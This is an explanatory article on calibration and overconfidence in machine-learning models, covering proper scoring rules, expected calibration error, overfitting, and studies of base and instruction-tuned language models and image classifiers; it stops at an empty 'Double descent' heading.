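# Do Systems Trained to Reduce Prediction Error Become Overconfident? Overfitting, Calibration and the Limits of Learned Models

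## What do prediction error, calibration and overconfidence mean?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or a scan into a diagnosis. Most models learn by predicting answers that are already on record. A formula measures the error in each prediction, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots are all trained by repeating this procedure many times.

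Most of these models also attach a probability to each answer, and people read that probability as the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that passes a patient to a doctor whenever its confidence is low. This works only if the network tends to have low confidence when it is wrong. If it makes a wrong diagnosis with 99% confidence, it doesn't refer the patient. It is hard to test whether training on prediction error causes such overconfidence, partly because "overconfidence" covers several failings, and each needs its own measurement.

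### Training loss and error on new data

The number that training tries to make small is the loss. Given N training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a recorded answer yᵢ, the training algorithm searches for a model h with a low average loss ℓ:

training loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Language models work the same way. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In basic training, the loss compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next.

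The goal is a low expected loss over all the examples the model might encounter, not just those whose answers are already known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call this expected loss the risk. Training loss is an estimate of the risk, but usually too low, because training selects parameters that do well on the training examples, and some of that success is due to chance.

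*Generalization*, a Boston University lecture, shows the effect using ten points taken from a smooth wave with random noise added. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, so it can pass through all ten points and have zero training error. But a cubic has the lowest error on ten new points from the same wave. The degree-9 curve has fitted the noise, which is the simplest case of overfitting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls the difference between loss on seen and unseen examples the generalization gap. Researchers estimate the loss on unseen examples by holding some examples out of training as a test set. This estimate is valid for new cases from the same source but may not be if the source changes.

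### Scoring a probability

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions it was not trained on. It assigns each answer a 90% probability of being right, and seven are right.

Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, takes the probability qᵢ that the model gave to what turned out to be true, and averages minus its logarithm:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ

Each right answer has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and each wrong one has a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.303. The average loss over the ten is about 0.76, and the three errors account for nine tenths of it. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero.

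The Brier score is gentler. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here the squared difference is 0.01 for seven answers and 0.81 for the other three, for an average of 0.25. Published figures need care because there are two conventions. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, adds up the squared differences over all the possible answers, which doubles the result to 0.50 for a question with two options.

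If the model had given 70% to each answer, its Brier score would have been 0.21 and its log loss about 0.61. No other single probability for all ten answers would have scored better on either measure. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster's expected loss is lowest when it reports the true probability.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its rate of success. In the formal version that Guo and colleagues use, this must hold at every level of confidence p:

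P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Of a hundred answers at 80%, eighty should be right. The model with ten answers at 90% misses by 0.20.

Real models produce many different confidences, rarely the same one twice, so the success rate at exactly 83.1% is not something a finite test can measure. The usual remedy is to group answers into bins of similar confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin m, and weight each bin by its share of the n answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

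ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The vertical bars discard the sign, so ECE registers a mismatch without its direction. For that reason Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report a second number, borrowed from psychology:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

These two measures can give very different results. If the model gives another ten answers at 60% confidence and eight are right, average confidence and accuracy over all twenty are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero. The ECE is still 0.20, because the model is overconfident on the first ten and underconfident on the second, and these gaps cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE.

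Ten answers can illustrate overconfidence, but they are too few to establish it. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident in each answer would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. As Michael and colleagues explain, overestimation is rating your own performance too highly, overplacement is exaggerating how much better you are than other people, and overprecision is being too certain that you know the truth. Confidence ratings for individual answers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer means overestimating the chance that it is right.

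Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of confidence in language models. Researchers read implicit confidence off the probabilities the model computes for its output tokens, while the model writes out explicit confidence when asked ("I'm 70% sure"). The formulas above apply to either. But the log loss used in basic training scores the token probabilities. It treats a percentage written in an answer as more text, and nothing in the formula directly ties that percentage to how often such answers are right.

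### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The model that gave 70% to every answer is perfectly calibrated on this test, but its confidence can't help anyone find the three wrong answers because it is the same for all ten. The model lacks discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, and ties count as half, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives:

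AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

C⁺ is the confidence of the right answer in a pair, and C⁻ is the confidence of the wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When every answer has the same confidence, every pair is a tie and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The opposite combination is also possible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. These confidence levels perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones but are very poorly calibrated. The table applies this pattern and one other to the same ten answers.

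| Confidence given to the ten answers | Overconfidence | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100% on the seven right, 99% on the three wrong | +0.30 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 100% on four of the right ones, 50% on the other six | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

The last row has the best loss by either measure. That model is calibrated, and it also sorts the answers to some extent, since every error lies among the six at 50%. Brier score and log loss reward both virtues at once, and for the Brier score the two contributions separate exactly. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the formula for a model that uses a limited set of confidence levels pₖ, with nₖ answers at each level and a fraction aₖ of them right:

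Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² + (1/n) Σ nₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called refinement, depends only on how the model has grouped its answers. For ten answers at 90%, the sum is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. Changing the label from 90% to 70% removes the 0.04 but leaves the 0.21. *Calibeating* (2022) describes refinement as the lowest Brier score that relabelling can reach. To score below 0.21, the model has to give different probabilities to different questions in the group, instead of one new label to them all.

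Therefore, neither low loss nor good calibration guarantees the other. Resin illustrates why good calibration does not guarantee a low loss with a forecaster who always predicts the base rate, the overall frequency of each outcome. This forecaster is calibrated but does not discriminate between cases at all.

### Two coins

A probability of 50% can stand for two different states of knowledge. If long testing has shown a coin to be fair, the right forecast for heads on the next toss is 50%. If a coin is bent and no one has ever tossed it, the forecast is also 50%, because there is no reason to favour either side. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this example to show that one probability cannot express the difference. The loss on the next toss cannot express it either, because it is 0.25 by the Brier score and about 0.69 by log loss for both coins, however they land.

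Watching the fair coin for another year leaves the forecast at 50%, a point that *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, makes about any fair coin. The uncertainty in that forecast is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance in the world. The bent coin's case also involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. If the bent coin lands heads 80 times in its first 100 tosses, a learner that began by treating every possible bias as equally likely will move its forecast to about 79%, and the remaining uncertainty will be mostly aleatoric.

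The three errors in the ten-answer example could be of either kind. If the questions were about coin tosses, no amount of study would have helped. But if one question was whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a dictionary would have provided the answer.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coins suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it depends on how the problem is described. For example, two groups that overlap on one measurement, so that chance seems to decide between them, may separate cleanly once a second measurement is available. Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities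 to a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain. The definitions do agree on the two coins described earlier, at least about which one involves more ignorance.

Whether data can remove an uncertainty depends on where the data come from, so the common shorthand that epistemic uncertainty is the kind "more data" removes can mislead. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations. All the training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin flip. At the second, one hidden flip has fixed the label permanently. A learner can collect a million labels at the first location and still give each possible label at the second a 50% chance,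 though a single observation there would reveal it. The learner's uncertainty about the second location is ignorance, yet no amount of data from the first location reduces it.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Illusion of mastery" is not a technical term, and people who suspect learning systems of it may have any of three failings in mind.

One claim is that a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. To test this, researchers need to measure the overconfidence figure on many questions the model has not seen and break it down by difficulty, so that overconfidence on hard questions does not cancel out underconfidence on easy ones. To attribute the overconfidence to training to reduce prediction error, they also need to compare the same model at successive stages of training, or two models that differ only in their loss. If the overconfidence appeared only after some other kind of training,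 reducing prediction error would not be the cause.

Overconfidence can also mean that a system cannot distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. An AUROC near 0.5 would support this, and so would a model that declines to answer no more often on the questions it would get wrong than on the rest. A high AUROC counts against it, even if the model's confidence is far too high overall. Servajean and Servajean warn that skill at the task affects how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, so a difference in AUROC between two models may reflect only a difference in ability.

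The last claim is that good predictions are mistaken for an understanding of what produces the data. The mistake may lie with the system's users as much as with the system. Calibration and discrimination on familiar cases cannot settle this claim, because different explanations of the data may give the same predictions for all of them, as the two possible hidden flips do in Young's construction. Informative tests use cases where the predictions differ, which can arise under changed conditions, after an intervention, or on inputs that training never covered. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam. One memorises every answer from past papers, while the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets 90% right on both old and new questions. The memoriser scores higher if the exam reuses old questions, so new questions are needed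 to reveal the difference in what they learned.

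## Does minimising prediction error in itself make a model overconfident?

Minimising prediction error does not in itself make a model overconfident, at least in theory, with the losses that developers normally use. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so training that lowers either should bring confidence closer to accuracy. But no real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so the theory also has to hold for models that fall short of it. The best evidence that it does comes from base models, language models trained only to predict the next token.

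### Why the true probability gives the lowest loss

Suppose a model has a true probability q of being right on a certain kind of question, and it reports a probability p. Its expected log loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Raising p reduces the loss when the answer is right and increases it when the answer is wrong. The slope shows where the two effects balance:

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

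The denominator is always positive, so the loss falls as p rises towards q, reaches its minimum at p = q, and grows once p passes q.

The same is true when there are many possible outcomes, as there are for the next token. The amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities qᵢ and the reported ones pᵢ:

excess loss = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

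The excess is never negative. It equals −Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is at most Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess is zero only when the two sets agree.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general definition. Let S(P, Q) be the expected loss of a forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule S is proper if, for every P and Q,

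S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. They trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

Some natural measures of error fail this test. The table shows the expected error of four reports when the true probability is 70%. Zero-one error counts a mistake whenever the option given the highest probability is wrong, and absolute error is 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome.

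| Reported probability | Log loss | Brier score | Zero-one error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Log loss and the Brier score are lowest at 70%, the true probability. Zero-one error is the same for every report above 50%, so it doesn't discourage exaggeration or reward it. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class it as proper but not strictly proper. Absolute error is lowest at 100%, and is equivalent to the linear score, which they show to be improper. A model trained to minimise absolute error would do best to report certainty whenever the true probability was above one half, so reducing prediction error by that measure would produce overconfidence. Language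 models and most classifiers train on log loss, which discourages overconfidence. In the table, a report of 90% raises log loss above its minimum by nearly twice as much as a report of 50%, though both are 20 points from the truth.

### When no simple adjustment would help

The derivation assumes that a model can report any probability for any input. Real models can produce only the forecasts their architecture allows, and training may not find the best of those. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising log loss under such limits can leave a model badly calibrated.

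Their example is logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a measurement x into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Half the examples belong to class 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0% below x = −1, 50% between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 100% above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives class 1 a probability of about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and about 83% at x = 1.1, where it is 100%. A model that reported 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

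A second stage that changed 79% to 50% and 83% to 100% would improve this classifier's calibration and make its probabilities more accurate. Błasiok and colleagues build their theory on this observation. Under a proper scoring rule, no relabelling of a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities can lower its expected loss. When a model is miscalibrated and the scoring rule is strictly proper, replacing each probability with the actual frequency lowers the loss, as relabelling 90% as 70% did for the earlier model with seven right answers out of ten.

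Neural networks can't easily represent every possible relabelling, because some of them jump abruptly between neighbouring values. So the theory considers only smooth adjustments. An adjustment adds η(f) to each prediction f, and the amounts added to two predictions may differ by no more than the predictions themselves do. The post-processing gap is the most that any such adjustment could reduce the expected loss. For the Brier score, with y equal to 1 or 0 and E meaning the average over the whole distribution of cases,

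gap = E[(y − f)²] − min E[(y − f − η(f))²]

where the adjusted predictions must stay between 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues compare this gap with the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. It is the largest value of E[(y − f)η(f)] that any smooth η between −1 and 1 can reach. They prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The argument against overconfidence rests on the left-hand inequality, which has a short proof. For any permitted η, let β = E[(y − f)η(f)]. Expanding the square shows that adding βη(f) to every prediction changes the loss by −2β² + β²E[η(f)²]. Since η(f)² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least β². Clipping the adjusted predictions to between 0 and 1 cannot raise the loss. A miscalibrated model therefore always has some loss that a simple adjustment could remove.

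If the true success rate of the ten-answer model is 70%, its smooth calibration error is 0.20 and its gap is 0.04, which is 0.20 squared. This squaring makes the guarantee weaker than it may look, because a gap of only 0.01 allows a calibration error of 0.10. A similar theorem holds for log loss, with the adjustment made to the logit, ln(f/(1 − f)), instead of the probability.

The theorem leaves open whether training closes the gap. Błasiok and colleagues prove that it does for one idealised procedure, which minimises the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If including an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, any adjustment that lowered the Brier score by more than λ would already be part of the best model. The gap is then at most λ, and the smooth calibration error at most √λ. For ordinary neural networks, they argue informally that a few extra layers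 can compute a smooth adjustment, so if one would noticeably lower the loss, the training algorithm or the developers would probably have found it. Logistic regression has no room for extra layers, which explains its failure. The argument concerns expected loss on new cases, which can be far from training loss when data are scarce.

### From tokens to answers

Even if a language model's token probabilities were perfectly calibrated, its answers might not be. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and each has its own probability. The log loss depends on the wording as well as the content. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from tokens to the meaning of answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

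To measure semantic calibration, researchers sample many responses to the same question and group those that give the same answer. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's confidence, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

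Nakkiran and colleagues then prove that the model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if a certain family of adjustments cannot lower its log loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every response in the largest group by the same factor, which may depend on the model's confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The proof works because the slope of the expected loss with respect to this factor, measured where the factor equals 1, is proportional to confidence minus accuracy. The slope is therefore zero at every level of confidence only if confidence and accuracy match.

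Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. We could lower its confidence to 60% by multiplying the probability of every response in the leading group for each question (all the "Paris" responses, for example) by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The relative probabilities of different wordings within a group would stay the same. Average log loss on these questions would fall by about 0.023 nats, a small improvement that requires no new knowledge of geography.

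Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that a base model has already made nearly all the improvements to its loss that are easy for it to learn. They do not prove this, but they point to a proof of a weaker claim, that after minimising loss over slightly larger networks, no adjustment that a small network can represent would reduce the loss further. The assumption is modest in one respect, because it allows the model's loss to be far above the lowest possible.

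A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must change its probabilities from the first token onwards. To do this, it must estimate how likely it is to end up giving that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the response, a small additional circuit can make the adjustment. The proof shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but does not establish whether training would produce it.

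These steps give a testable condition for calibration. A base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it cannot predict the correct answer.

### Which models turned out to be calibrated

The condition should hold for base models that answer directly. It should often fail for chain-of-thought answers, where a model writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer to a hard problem may be unpredictable until the reasoning is done. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with rewards or human preferences, because those methods do not minimise a proper loss. In both cases, the theory allows for miscalibration but does not predict it.

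Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used both base models and "instruct" models, which are post-trained to follow instructions. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought.

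For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses using the model's unaltered probabilities. They took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and ran more than 650 evaluations. They extracted most of the mathematical answers with simple text processing, and used another language model to extract and group the factual ones. They tested six configurations, pairing each of the two kinds of model with each of the three answer styles.

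| Model and answer style | Did the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, full sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Instruct, word or phrase | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruct, full sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
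| Instruct, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only the two configurations that the theory singled out were reliably calibrated. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated about as well as much larger ones, and among base models answering directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can therefore be wrong much of the time without being overconfident, if its samples disagree often enough.

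Base models with chain of thought are underconfident partly because the test measures confidence as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. On GSM8K, the most common answer was right close to 100% of the time, but many individual chains of reasoning reached a different answer, so measured confidence was well below accuracy.

In one comparison, Mistral-7B was significantly miscalibrated after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The two earlier versions, the base model and one further trained on example responses, were both trained with log loss and were better calibrated. This suggests that log loss was not the cause, though the comparison covers only one model family.

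The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the original model tended to be poorly calibrated. The worst cases were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences. This supports the mechanism but doesn't rule out other explanations, since the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

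Some of the predictions were not new, since Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had reported that post-training and chain of thought can harm calibration. The theory's main contribution is to explain these findings together with the good calibration of base models. The experiments are broad enough that the base models' good calibration is hard to dismiss as luck with one model or prompt.

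### Familiar cases, and only on average

These results all concern expected loss over the distribution the data came from. Nakkiran and colleagues treat their test sets as part of the training distribution, which is plausible for common kinds of question because the training text is large and varied. They would not expect the same on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. If most of the text that addresses a question repeats a false belief, a model lowers its log loss by giving that belief a high probability. Its confidence may then match how often people write it but be far above its accuracy.

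Calibration is also an average over cases, so a model can be calibrated overall but overconfident on some of them. Suppose a model reports 70% on every question, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. If it gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, it is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones. Reducing the loss would help if the model could distinguish the two groups, because reporting 90% and 50% would lower its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a version of their theorem in which a model is calibrated on each of two distributions if and only if no adjustment lowers its loss, including adjustments that treat the two distributions differently. Their four datasets are easy to tell apart, but when a group of questions is difficult to recognise, the theory does not rule out overconfidence within it.

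The theorem covers only the most common answer, so the probabilities of the less common ones may still be wrong. The experiments also don't test what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the match between confidence and correctness as one of four kinds of calibration. Another is whether a model's outputs follow a distribution that the prompt asks for. They report that GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, may choose 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10.

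### Errors that build up over long text

In training, a model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but when it writes a long passage, it predicts from its own earlier output. A slightly odd token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so the model soon leaves the distribution it learned from.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measure overconfidence by comparing two averages. Entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty as it writes, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token it generates. Log loss is the same average for tokens in human text. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal. Entropy below log loss tends to produce repetitive text, and Cao and colleagues call such a model overconfident. Entropy above log loss is underconfidence, and tends to produce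 incoherent text.

The tests covered 19 base models from four families on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, with samples of up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising, to well above the log loss. A small error at each step can account for this. If a model's divergence from the true distribution is ε, its entropy at step t can in theory differ from its log loss by as much as ε + √(εt), which grows with the length of the text.

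The problem persisted in larger models. On the two kinds of prose, calibration error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large would have only about 11% less error. On code the power was about −0.3, so the same increase would roughly halve the error. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are responsible. In their simplified model, generation goes wrong after any token that appeared only once in training. Human prose has such a long tail of rare words that more data keeps adding new ones, while the tail for code is shorter. The measured rates roughly match this account, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

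So low loss on single tokens does not guarantee calibration over a long passage, but base models err towards too much uncertainty rather than overconfidence. Developers usually reduce this uncertainty by making improbable tokens less likely, either with a sampling setting or through instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues found that both methods lower the entropy but raise the log loss on human text, and that the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. They also proved that a developer could in principle calibrate the entropy without raising the log loss, by predicting how much uncertainty would follow each possible next token and adjusting the model accordingly. But this is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

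## How does overfitting produce overconfidence?

Averaged over all the cases a model might meet, log loss and the Brier score are lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. But training lowers the loss on a finite sample, in which each case has a single recorded answer. A model with enough parameters can fit every one of those answers. Once it gets them all right, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, even if it is no more accurate on new cases.

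### Why the weights keep growing

Logistic regression shows the mechanism most simply. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and gives the first of two classes a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If yᵢ is +1 for examples of the first class and −1 for the second,

training log loss = (1/N) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ))

The product yᵢsᵢ, called the margin, is positive when the model puts example i in the correct class. If some set of weights makes every margin positive, the training data are separable, and doubling all those weights doubles every margin and shrinks every term in the sum. Scaling the weights up further always lowers the loss and moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

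For an example with a margin of 2, the model gives the correct class a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Doubling the weights raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.018. With weights five times as large as the original, the probability is 99.995% and the loss is 0.00005. Scaling the weights doesn't change which class the model assigns to any input, so its error rate on new cases stays the same.

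The last layer of a neural network classifier works much the same way, and the earlier layers can transform the inputs until the training examples are separable. As Guo and colleagues point out, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its log loss by raising its confidence.

Suppose 80% of patients with a certain pattern on a scan have a disease. If a model could use only that pattern, it would minimize its training loss by predicting the disease with a probability of 80%. But each scan also has its own noise, which a large model can use to distinguish the training patients with the disease from those without it. The model can then assign a probability of 99% to every recorded diagnosis, which reduces the training loss from 0.50 to 0.01.

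The specks say nothing about new patients. If the model gives each of them a 99% chance of having the disease, its expected log loss is

−0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.93

A model that is right about 80% of new patients has an expected loss of 0.50 if it reports 80% confidence and 1.38 if it reports 99.9%. A test of accuracy alone could not distinguish these two cases.

Memorising can also reduce accuracy. If the model copied the diagnosis of the training patient with the most similar specks, it would be right only when the two patients happened to have the same diagnosis, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If it made these predictions with 99% confidence, its loss would be about 1.48.

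### Falling error, rising loss

Guo and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2017, using image classifiers that are now old. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

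They also tracked the test error and test log loss of a 110-layer ResNet during training. Both dropped at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the researchers reduced the size of the training steps. After that, the log loss rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

In a simplified example, a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. If it gets 71 right at 75% confidence, its log loss is 0.61. If it later gets 73 right at 99% confidence, its log loss rises to 1.25 despite the two extra right answers, because each of the 27 remaining errors adds over three times as much to the loss.

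Guo and colleagues then varied the networks' design. Calibration error grew substantially when they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and when they widened a 14-layer ResNet. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration.

Weight decay had the opposite effect. It penalizes large weights in the loss, so finite weights minimize the loss even when the data are separable. In the 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that maximized accuracy. The researchers did not claim causation, but the separable-data mechanism would predict this result.

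Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the loss into calibration error and refinement error and tracked both during training. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times. Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest, but in this experiment that point minimized neither error. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point by refinement error alone, because a simple adjustment can correct calibration afterwards.

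### How closely overconfidence follows overfitting

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) compared training networks on repeated data with training them on fresh data. The task was to tell cars from trucks in artificially generated images. In one condition, a network trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, and in the other, it trained on a million images, each used once.

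Early in training on the repeated images, the network was still wrong on more than 20% of test images, but its expected calibration error was below 0.05 on both training and test images. By batch 992 it had become overconfident, making most of its predictions with at least 90% confidence. By batch 4,032 it made almost no errors on the training images, and its calibration error on test images was close to its error rate. The two are equal when a model is 100% confident in every answer, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then its error rate. When the network was trained on fresh images, its calibration error on test images stayed at about 0.05 or below, even when it was making many mistakes.

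Across several architectures, Carrell and colleagues found that networks were nearly calibrated on their own training data, and that

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

They observed this pattern in their experiments and don't expect it to hold everywhere. Where it holds, a model that makes errors at about the same rate on old and new cases must be nearly calibrated on the new ones. A large gap between the two error rates makes overconfidence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

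### Newer image classifiers

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become more overconfident as they became larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 180 image models from 16 families. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Two of the best, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, did not use convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on.

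Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher calibration error, but the difference was small compared with the gain in accuracy. For example, the larger of two Vision Transformers had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. Some such comparisons also depend on how researchers compute ECE. In one set of models, the number of bins determined whether ECE rose or fell as the error rate increased.

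More data did not explain the improvement, since increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images made one family of networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on its calibration. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters but did not establish how. Their results still show that more accurate networks are not always more overconfident.

Overconfidence increased when the test images differed from the training images. The researchers tested the models on versions of ImageNet with blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Most models were slightly overconfident on the clean photographs and became more overconfident as the corruption increased, because their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. On the corrupted images, larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern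 on clean images.

One family of models, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean images. Corrupting the images pushed models in general towards overconfidence, which offset this family's underconfidence and improved its calibration. Its developers had used label smoothing, which trains a model towards targets somewhat below 100%. Minderer and colleagues argue that label smoothing lowers confidence on all images without making it a better guide to how difficult each one is.

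### Double descent

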